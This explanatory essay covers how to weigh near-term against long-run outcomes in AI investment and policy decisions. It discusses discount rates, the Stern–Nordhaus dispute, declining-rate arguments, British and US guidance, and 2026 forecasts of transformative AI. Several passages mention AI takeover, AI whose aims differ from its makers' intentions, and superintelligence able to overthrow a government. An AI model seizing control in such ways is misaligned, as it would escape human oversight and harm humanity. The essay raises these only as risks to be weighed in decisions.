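# Weighting near-term against long-run outcomes in AI strategy and investment decisions

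## The decisions at stake and the arithmetic of comparing years

Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) often involve weighing an outcome a year or two away against one decades or even millennia away. Economists have standard methods for comparing benefits that fall in different years, but these methods need inputs that people dispute, such as when very powerful AI will arrive and how much the interests of people not yet born should count. Four decisions show the range of the problem, and "near-term" and "long-run" mean something different in each.

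### Four decisions

An AI company has to reserve data centres well before it knows what they will earn. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building and reserving them takes a year or two. Anthropic's revenue had started the year at about $10 billion annualised, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Amodei thought it about as likely as not that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, but he was less sure how soon the revenue would follow, perhaps one or two years later and at most five. He reckoned that a company that buys for the fast case goes bankrupt if it is a year early, while one that buys too little cannot meet demand. In this decision, the near term is the next few quarters of revenue and the long run extends only to about 2030.

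A government can back its own companies in a race, or it can work more slowly on building institutions able to inspect and restrain AI development. The United States faced this choice openly in 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. By September Amodei had proposed a ladder of international agreements: a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and finally a full pause, which Amodei considered the hardest to achieve. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) identifies the main obstacles as the wish to beat China and the resistance of President Donald Trump. Trump has declared that the country opposes "anything to control or stifle"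 the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The institutions that existed by November were limited. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* mentions an agreed dialogue with China, a channel for AI-related incidents and a one-page voluntary accord with the companies.

People who argue about the US-China AI race measure the near term in months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. For a government, the long run is the working life of an institution or a treaty, which can be decades. Since 2018, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has allowed calculations for public projects to run to 125 years.

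A foundation that wants AI to go well can spend its money now, or invest it and spend later. Which is better depends largely on when *transformative AI* arrives, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord at Forethought, suggests signs of its arrival, such as the AI having doubled the global rate of technological progress, or being able to take over from humanity if its aims weren't what its makers intended. In this field, *timelines* means a probability distribution over the date of arrival, which gives the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030, by 2040, and so on.

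In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers three dates by which AI research could become fully automatic: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Automatic research matters because it could set off an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Such a period could lead to *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humanity against its will. It could also give a single company or state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A foundation has to consider how likely each date is and how much good a grant would do if that date proved right. Forethought calls this expected good, given a date, *leverage*. For such a funder, the near term is the year or so before the end of 2027, and the long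 run is some twenty years of investing and grant-making, though the funder may hope that the good it does will last much longer.

Finally, a developer may have a system that could do enormous good or kill everyone, and must choose when to deploy it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once. A better surgeon may become available later, but each day of waiting carries a small risk of death. The near term here is the length of the delay, which is less than ten years in most versions of Bostrom's model.

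For this developer, the length of the long run depends on whose interests count. The *person-affecting view*, as Bostrom uses the term, counts only the interests of people who already exist, so the long run ends with their lives. Bostrom supposes that medicine after a successful launch would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. The *impersonal view* also counts everyone who might exist later. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. They start "the far future" about 100 years after the decision, and observe that a pundit who takes a long-term view usually means the next five or ten years.

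### Expected value and present value

Comparing such outcomes requires one calculation for uncertainty and another for time. The *expected value* of an option is the average of the values it might produce, weighted by probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of doing 500 units of good, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 50 units. The units can be lives, years of healthy life or money, as long as they are the same for every option.

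The calculation for time starts from a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which someone counts a later benefit for less than the same benefit now. People have several reasons for doing so, among them the expectation that later generations will be richer. If the rate is r, a benefit t years away has a *discount factor* of 1/(1 + r)^t. The benefit multiplied by its discount factor is its *present value*, and a project with benefits in many years has a present value equal to the sum of them all. For 100 units of benefit at 3 percent a year:

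- in 10 years, 100 / 1.03^10 = 100 / 1.344, or about 74 units today
- in 100 years, 100 / 1.03^100 = 100 / 19.22, or about 5 units today

The same sum at other rates and distances gives these present values for 100 units:

| Benefit arrives in | 0 percent | 1 percent | 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| 10 years | 100 | 91 | 74 |
| 100 years | 100 | 37 | 5 |
| 1,000 years | 100 | 0.005 | 15 trillionths |

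The choice between a 1 percent and a 3 percent discount rate hardly matters over the two years it takes to build a data centre, but over a millennium it outweighs nearly everything else in the calculation.

Governments sometimes use a rate that changes over time. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a standard rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, lower rates after that, and a separate rate of 1.5 percent for effects on health and life. For projects that reach beyond 50 years, it also requires a test that leaves out *pure time preference*, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later. The test begins at 3 percent, and its factor for year 10 is 0.7441, in line with the 74 units above. By year 100 the factor is 0.0774, so 100 units count as nearly 8, compared with about 5 at a constant 3 percent. All these rates apply to values already adjusted for inflation.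 The ministry adopted the general approach in 2003, and this edition of the guidance dates from February 2026. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) contains an independent review of the approach and the ministry's response.

The foundation's problem needs both calculations. If the good from a grant comes in the year that transformative AI arrives, then the present expected value of the grant is

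Σ p(t) × L(t) × D(t),

where p(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t, L(t) is the leverage of the grant if it does, and D(t) is the discount factor for that year. The symbol Σ means that the funder adds up the products for all years. A funder with no discount rate sets D(t) to 1 throughout, and is left with probability times leverage.

### What the weighting turns on

Behind the symbols are five questions, and they come up in all four decisions, though with very different force.

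- How much do later benefits count? The answer covers both the discount rate and the choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views. A higher rate does not always favour the faster option. In Bostrom's basic model a rate of 3 percent makes the best launch date later, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life and leaves the danger of dying soon at almost full weight.
- When does transformative AI arrive? Ord reckons that a book needs about five years, from first plan to real influence. If AI arrives in three, the author has probably wasted the effort.
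- What does effort achieve at each date? An early arrival would find few people at work on the problem, so each might accomplish more. A late one leaves time to find out what works.
- What compounds? Invested money grows, and researchers train other researchers. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources, at 10 to 25 percent a year. Ten years of that would multiply its resources by somewhere between 2.6 and 9.3. Whether a technical lead grows in the same way is a separate matter.
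- What lasts? Rivals may erase a six-month lead within a year or two. A regime or a set of values might instead reach *lock-in*, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. Even a lasting effect is a reason to act only if someone can foresee whether it will be good.

How much weight to give later benefits is mainly a question of values. The other questions are mainly factual, though they concern the future and the evidence on some of them is poor.

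### Same values, different forecasts, and the reverse

Two foundations can value every outcome alike and still choose different grants. Suppose that neither discounts future outcomes and each has one grant to make. They could pay a team to write detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques, which Forethought rates as most valuable if AI comes soon. Or they could pay for outreach to college students, which it rates as much less valuable on a 2027 timeline than on a 2035 one. Suppose also that the planning does 10 units of good if AI research is fully automated in 2027 and 2 units if that happens in 2035, while the outreach does nothing in the first case and 8 units in the second. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity no other dates are possible.

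A foundation that gives 2027 a probability of 70 percent expects 7.6 units from the planning (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) and 2.4 from the outreach, so it funds the planning. A foundation that gives 2027 only 20 percent expects 3.6 units from the planning and 6.4 from the outreach, so it funds the outreach. The choice changes at a probability of 37.5 percent. The two foundations differ only in their forecasts, though each could easily think the other short-sighted or complacent. Such gaps are common. Ord discusses two well-informed forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose middle estimates for broadly similar milestones are a decade or more apart.

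Suppose two developers agree on every fact. Both believe that launching superintelligence today carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and that twenty years of safety work would cut the risk to 1 percent. Both accept Bostrom's starting assumptions that people alive now have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, and that the yearly risk of death is constant in each case.

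The developer who holds the person-affecting view adds up expected years of life for existing people and launches now, because waiting lowers the total. An immediate launch gives each of them 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years on average. During a twenty-year wait, about 39 percent of them would die of ordinary causes, and the average would be about 856 years, with 15.7 during the wait and 840.7 after it.

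The developer who holds the impersonal view also considers all later generations. Greaves and MacAskill note that humanity has more than 200,000 years ahead of it if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species. A twenty-year delay uses up 0.01 percent of that time and raises the chance of getting the rest from 90 to 99 percent. So this developer waits, unless the delay brings more than about a 9 percent chance of another civilisation-ending catastrophe. More research on the risk of launching would not by itself lead the two developers to the same decision, since they already agree about that risk.

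*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a milder version of this split. It analyzes when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. In its model, a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and people who care only about their own survival should accept even greater risks. One consequence is that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger to humanity, because selfish actors may be willing to launch at a level of risk that humanity should refuse.

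## Why and by how much a later outcome might count for less

Economists usually derive a discount rate from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much of its income a nation should save. The formula combines judgements about fairness between generations with forecasts of economic growth, and people who disagree about the rate do not always notice which of the two they are disputing.

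### The Ramsey formula

An extra £100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists use the number η (eta) to express how quickly the value of extra money falls as consumption rises. They treat the value of an extra pound to someone who consumes an amount c as proportional to c^(−η). Doubling consumption therefore halves the value of an extra pound if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

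Now suppose that consumption per person grows at a rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times as large. Growth then multiplies the value of an extra pound by e^(−ηgt). Suppose also that whoever makes the comparison gives well-being itself less weight the later it comes, at a yearly rate δ (delta). That multiplies the value by e^(−δt). Together,

e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t),

so an extra pound loses value at the yearly rate

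r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is pure time preference and ηg is the wealth effect. Only δ discounts well-being itself. Someone who thinks people in 2126 matter as much as people today will set δ to zero, but may still discount money at 2 or 3 percent because people in 2126 will probably be richer. The wealth effect is negative when consumption shrinks. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, with η at 1 and δ at zero, r is −1 percent and a later pound counts for more than one today.

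The same η also determines how much weight an extra pound gets when it goes to a richer or poorer person today. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British finance ministry, recommend a value of 1.25. At that value, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income. Raising η to justify a high discount rate therefore also strengthens the case for redistributing income today.

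### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Stern called for large, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the standard models of climate policy, replied in *The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006) that this conclusion would not hold under discounting assumptions consistent with markets at the time. The 2007 version of his model used much higher values than Stern did.

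| | δ | η | g | r | 100 units of harm in 100 years count today as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 24.9 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.47 |

Preventing $100 billion of damage a century from now is worth paying up to $25 billion today on Stern's values, but less than half a billion on Nordhaus's, a difference of a factor of about 53.

*Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes Nordhaus as blaming "an extreme assumption about discounting". Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, although people often retell the dispute as a quarrel about whether to be patient. The rest of the gap comes from η and g, which reflect a view about inequality and a forecast of growth. With Stern's δ and Nordhaus's other values, the rate is still 4.1 percent, and the $100 billion of damage counts as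 $1.8 billion.

The two economists also disagreed about where the values should come from. Stern argued from ethics and found no good reason to count later people for less, except that they might never exist. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the formula would match the return capital actually earns. Market returns are imperfect evidence of what one generation owes another, because people not yet born do not trade. They also include a reward for bearing risk, which can be large. Freeman and Groom put the real yield on long-dated British government bonds at about 2 percent and the extra return on shares at about 5 percent.

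Stern's approach has a different problem, which is that it can justify very large spending now to prevent small losses in the distant future. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern* repeats an example in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Nordhaus calculated that Stern's test would justify spending 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it now. The figure is so large because the damage grows with the economy, and with η at 1 this growth exactly cancels the wealth effect. The damage is then discounted at only 0.1 percent a year, so the total includes something like a thousand years of it. The exact figure depends on the set-up, and the values in the table give about 8 percent of consumption. Nordhaus's own values would justify spending roughly $200 million. He also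 worried that a government that hardly discounts the future might start a war today to prevent a shift in the balance of power two centuries away.

A defender of low rates can answer that both examples assume foresight nobody has. If a forecast for 2200 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and otherwise there is no wrinkle, the justified payment falls a thousandfold even if the discount rate stays the same. That seems to be the right answer to the wrinkle example, though it means that someone who uses a low rate has to be much more careful about forecasts than someone who uses a high one.

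### What each reason for discounting applies to

People give four reasons for counting later benefits for less. These are easy to confuse because each can produce a yearly percentage, but they cover different things.

| Reason | Money | Lives and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Later people will be richer | Yes | Not directly |
| The benefit may never arrive | Yes | Yes |
| Capital earns a return | Yes | Only through the cost of saving lives |
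| Later simply counts less | Disputed | Disputed |

A vaccine that saves someone's life in 2080 helps that person just as much even if incomes have risen. For this reason, British officials set a separate discount rate of 1.5 percent for health by taking the standard 3.5 percent and removing the 2 points that came from the wealth effect. Freeman and Groom would get nearly the same result by converting health into money year by year, letting its price rise with incomes at about 2 percent a year, and discounting it at the same rate as everything else. The two methods agree because a richer society will pay more for an extra year of life.

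The return on capital can be a reason to count later damage for less. At 5 percent a year, £1,000 grows to about £131,500 in a century, so a government that would spend £1,000 now to prevent £100,000 of damage in 2126 could do better by investing the money and paying for the damage. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that this works only if somebody actually invests the money and passes it on, and if money can make up for the harm. Money cannot compensate people who have died, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

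Hayden Holmes observes in the York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* that health cannot be put in a bank either. Holmes adds that many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later in life, which is the opposite of impatience.

But the money that buys health can wait, which creates a puzzle that Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described in 1983. Suppose that £1 million saves ten lives in whatever year a ministry spends it. If the ministry discounts the money at 3 percent but does not discount the lives, waiting another year always makes the programme look cheaper per life, so the ministry never starts. Many health economists concluded that lives and money must be discounted at the same rate. Another response is to accept that waiting could be right. If the price of saving a life stayed fixed for ever while investments grew, waiting would save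 more people, and a planner who cared equally about all of them would have a reason to wait. Waiting is usually a bad idea because cheap opportunities disappear or the money gets spent on something else in the meantime, and neither is a reason to think that a later life matters less.

### Whether later well-being counts for less in itself

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination, although he also worked out the case with a positive rate. Henry Sidgwick had made much the same argument in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), writing that from a universal point of view, the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. The only difference he allowed was that effects on later people are less certain.

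Parfit turned this into an argument about particular victims. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the injury is as bad whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks an injury matters 1 percent less for every mile between the victim and the person responsible. Cowen and Parfit added the case of a young person who must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. A yearly discount rate makes such an exchange look reasonable. At Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, one death today counts for as much as about 1,700 deaths in 500 years, or 2.9 million in 1,000. The argument doesn't depend on a forecast, since the deaths are certain by assumption.

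Those who defend pure time preference mostly accept that the position is attractive and object to what follows from it. Kenneth Arrow, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), argued that equal treatment of all generations would demand too much of the present one. In the simplest growth model, where capital earns a constant return ρ and output comes from capital alone, the best share of income to save is

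(1/η) × (1 − δ/ρ).

With a return of 4 percent and Stern's values, this share comes to 97.5 percent, a figure the economist Partha Dasgupta used to criticize the Stern Review. Nordhaus's values give a more plausible 31 percent. Raising η to 2 while keeping δ at 0.1 percent gives 49 percent. The model leaves out technological progress, which would lower the share by making later people richer without any sacrifice by earlier ones.

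Parfit's more basic reply was that if there is a limit to what one generation must give up for others, a theory should include that limit. A discount rate is a poor substitute, he argued, because it also excuses people who could prevent a distant disaster with almost no sacrifice. This reply seems right insofar as Arrow's worry is about the size of the sacrifice. But it leaves a planner without a simple formula, since nobody has said exactly where the limit lies.

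Tjalling Koopmans raised a mathematical difficulty with weighting all periods equally in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). If the future is endless, one unit of well-being every year and two units every year both add up to infinity, so the totals cannot show that the second is better. Koopmans proved that any ranking of endless futures that meets a few plausible conditions, such as not jumping in response to tiny changes, must favour earlier periods in some cases. One response is to compare running totals, which puts the two-unit world ahead from the first year on but leaves some pairs of futures unranked. Another is to deny that the future is endless. Any constant yearly chance of extinction, however small, makes the expected sum finite without pure time preference. It would also be odd for a child's injury in 2126 to matter less because infinite sums are hard to compare.

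The remaining defence appeals to partiality. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complain that Stern ignored "agent-relative" ethics, on which people may rightly give more weight to those close to them. They trace the idea to David Hume and think it matches public attitudes around the world. Most people care more about their children than about strangers, and few think this a mistake. But partiality drops steeply over two or three generations and is slight after that, rather than fading at a constant yearly rate, so it gives no reason to rank people born in 2900 below people born in 2600. Cowen and Parfit also doubted that partiality extends to serious harm, since parents may spend more on their own child but may not poison somebody else's.

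Unlike any of these, the person-affecting view treats people born next year the same as people born in a thousand years, and it is compatible with giving full weight to the later years of everyone now alive.

### When a yearly danger works as a discount rate

Stern's 0.1 percent was an allowance for extinction, not for impatience. A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that something happens, if it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t, which for small h is almost equal to the discount factor 1/(1 + h)^t. So a planner who cares equally about all years, but thinks a catastrophe could cut them off, will in effect discount at h. The chance that humanity ends within a century is about 9.5 percent at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, and would be 63 percent at 1 percent.

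The equivalence holds only while the hazard stays constant. Suppose instead that the hazard is 1 percent a year for twenty years and 0.01 percent a year after that, perhaps because people are building a dangerous technology that they will later learn to control.

| Years from now | Chance of survival, hazard always 1% | Chance of survival, hazard falls after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
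| 100 | 37% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% |

Twenty years of danger at 1 percent a year reduce the value of a later benefit by 18 percent, whether the benefit comes in year 100 or year 1,000. A planner who applies that 1 percent rate to the whole millennium understates the chance of survival by a factor of about 17,000.

The mistake is worse when the decision is about reducing extinction risk itself. If the risk stays at 1 percent a year forever, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and eliminating this year's risk adds about one year. If the risk is temporary, humanity can expect about 8,200 more years, and eliminating this year's risk adds 83. Someone who includes extinction risk in a fixed discount rate assumes that nothing can reduce it, so that rate is a poor way to appraise work that aims to do so.

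For AI, then, how much to discount later outcomes depends heavily on whether the risk falls mostly in the years around the arrival of transformative AI or continues indefinitely. Nobody has good data on this. But uncertainty about a hazard rate does not justify discounting at the average of the possible rates, and the same is true of any uncertain rate.

### Why an uncertain rate should fall with distance

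The economist Martin Weitzman gave the argument in 1998. Suppose that the right discount rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent for the whole of the future, with even odds. The natural move is to use the average, 4 percent. Weitzman's point was that one should average the present values, and then see what single rate would have produced the result. For 100 units of benefit:

| Benefit arrives in | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Effective rate |
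|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 90.5 | 50.8 | 70.7 | 3.5% |
| 100 years | 37.0 | 0.12 | 18.5 | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 0.69 | almost nothing | 0.35 | 1.1% |

After a century the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing, so the average is roughly half the value in the 1 percent case. Discounting at a flat 4 percent would give 2.0 units, about a ninth of the correct average. The effective rate of 1.7 percent is an average over the hundred years, and the rate from year 100 to year 101 is only 1.02 percent. Economists call this one-year rate a forward rate, and official schedules of declining rates use forward rates.

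The same logic applies to hazard rates. If humanity faces a constant danger and nobody knows whether it is high or low, most of the futures in which humanity survives for a thousand years are ones where the danger was low.

In 2004 Christian Gollier noticed that the effective rate rises with time if one calculates what £1 invested today will be worth later, rather than what a later benefit is worth today. In a century £1 becomes £2.70 at 1 percent and £868 at 7 percent. The average is £435, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3 percent. The same uncertainty therefore seemed to support both falling and rising rates. Gollier and Weitzman together resolved the conflict in 2010. People who have earned 7 percent for a century will be very rich, so an extra pound will mean little to them. Once the calculation allows for this, both methods give a declining rate.

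The decline also depends on the uncertainty lasting. If a high rate one year does little to predict the rate ten years later, good and bad spells largely cancel. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and too brief to lower the rate much. Only doubt about which long-run pattern of growth the economy will follow produced an appreciable decline, of about 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years. This decline is much gentler than the one in the example above, where the two possible rates are far apart and permanent.

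Weitzman later applied the same calculation to disagreement among economists. *Gamma Discounting* (2001) used more than 2,000 economists' opinions of the discount rate, which averaged about 4 percent, and arrived at a rate that falls towards zero for the very distant future. This application is more doubtful because it treats the economists' answers as probabilities. That makes sense where they disagree about growth, but where they disagree about how much their descendants matter, it is unclear what the probabilities would refer to.

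### What governments prescribe

Official bodies have studied these questions and, as Freeman and Groom note, often reach different conclusions. British officials follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a manual for appraising public spending. The Treasury revised its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, and the University of York (2026) reported that the headline rate fell from 3.5 percent to 3 percent. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in Freeman and Groom's review in full and five more in part, and promised a new review every five years.

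The old rate of 3.5 percent added 1 percent for catastrophic risk to a Ramsey calculation, which consisted of 0.5 percent for pure time preference and a wealth effect of 1 × 2 percent (η times the growth rate). Freeman and Groom point out that the growth figure described 1949 to 1999. They lower it to 1.5 percent, raise η to 1.25, and subtract half a percentage point because the possibility of a deep slump makes safe savings more valuable. This gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5, or 1.875 percent. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance, they settle on 2 percent for risk-free benefits.

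The final percentage point needed a new justification. In the old guidance it covered the risks of extinction, individual death and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom keep the point but treat it as an allowance for ordinary risk, because most public projects bring the greatest benefits when the economy is already doing well. For projects that bring their benefits in disasters, such as preparations for a pandemic, they recommend subtracting half a point from the 2 percent. Some work on AI risk seems to fit that description, though their examples do not include it.

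Their schedule for standard projects discounts at 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent up to year 75 and 2.25 percent up to year 125. A benefit of 100 units in a hundred years would count as 7.8 today, compared with 5.1 under the old schedule. For disaster protection, the rates start at 1.5 percent and fall to 0.75 percent, and the same benefit would count as 34. Their proposal would also drop the test that sets pure time preference to zero. Departments would instead publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, and people could then debate fairness separately.

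The United States lowered its discount rates and then raised them again. Federal agencies get their instructions from Circular A-4, a White House budget office document. Its 2003 version prescribes 3 percent for effects on consumption and 7 percent for effects on investment. The Biden administration replaced both rates in November 2023. *Circular A-4* (2025), an article in an environmental economics journal, explains that the new central rate was 2 percent. For projects that displace private investment, agencies would no longer use 7 percent and would instead convert the lost investment into the consumption it would have produced. This method still counts the return on capital but doesn't treat it as a reason to ignore later people.

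The budget office withdrew this version in 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records. President Trump had ordered the change, and EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* mentions experts who raised a legal objection to it. A benefit of 100 units in a century is worth 13.8 today at 2 percent but 0.12 at 7 percent, so returning to the older text can reduce the weight of distant benefits by a factor of more than a hundred, though the 2003 text allows agencies to show results at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

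None of these rates suits a decision that could change the course of the economy. The Ramsey formula takes growth as given, but a decision about transformative AI might raise growth to 10 percent a year or end it. Freeman and Groom recommend analysing welfare directly, instead of using a standard rate, for projects that could alter the growth rate and for any benefit more than 125 years away. They would handle extinction and lock-in with methods that put a value on keeping options open. If AI did bring 10 percent growth, with η at 1, an extra pound in thirty years would be worth about 94 percent less than one today through the wealth effect alone. That effect would not reduce the value of a life saved in thirty years. The same mechanism is why some economists look to interest rates for evidence on AI timelines.

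## When transformative AI may arrive and what the forecasts are worth

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038. His 80 percent interval is wide, running from 3 to 100 years, so he sees a one in ten chance that it arrives before about 2029 and a one in ten chance that it arrives after about 2126.

### Forecasts of different events

Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Kokotajlo's distribution that spring was much earlier than Ord's. It covered the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a peak in 2028, a median in 2030 and an 80 percent interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. The peak comes before the median because the event can't happen in the past but could happen very late. Although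 2028 was the most likely single year, Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then.

Ord, Kokotajlo and other forecasters are predicting different milestones. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "automated coder", AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also forecast AI that can automate all white-collar work. A superhuman AI researcher might lead to the remaining milestones within months, but that is itself a forecast about how an intelligence explosion would go.

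Several people published new numerical forecasts in November 2026. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported the views of Kokotajlo and of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave an even more urgent warning, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

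| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa, METR | Feb 2026 | AI does 99 percent of AI research | Around 2032 |
| Ord, Forethought | Mar 2026 | AI doubles the rate of progress and could take over | Median 2038 |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | Mar 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
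| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65 percent before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | Nov 2026 | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Nov 2026 | The same | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
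| Christiano, in thezvi | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

The gap between the earliest and latest dates is much larger than most of the disagreement about the next two years. Erdil and Kokotajlo told Patel that the difference between 20 percent and more than 50 percent was not huge, and that either number was high enough to require a serious plan, though this was still their main disagreement. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is earlier than his previous forecast. Ord had quoted his median for automating all remote work as 2045.

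Some of these forecasts also depend on policy. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and so does Christiano. Someone deciding whether to support a slowdown can use such a forecast unadjusted, because it describes what happens without one. A foundation planning its 2030 budget should shift some probability to later years to allow for a possible slowdown, whether or not it helps bring one about.

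### Why several forecasts moved in November

The largest influence was a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company examining training data, computing power and results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the factor was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

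METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, though with much uncertainty. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which implies a speed-up factor close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use for AI's own contribution. When they updated their own model's forecasts in August, even the most aggressive set, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

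They then tried several ways of getting from 1.7 to a date. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Projecting employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028. They also kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7, and the median of those runs was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the speed-up in May to have been just 1.2. This filtering is less informative than it looks, because the old model had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to what happened. The runs that match are therefore unusual, and some may match for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why the model had failed.

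The evidence behind the 1.9 is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the gain, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

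OpenAI has released more data and reached a milder conclusion. It found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Its AI agents were still becoming more useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate varied widely by type of task, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

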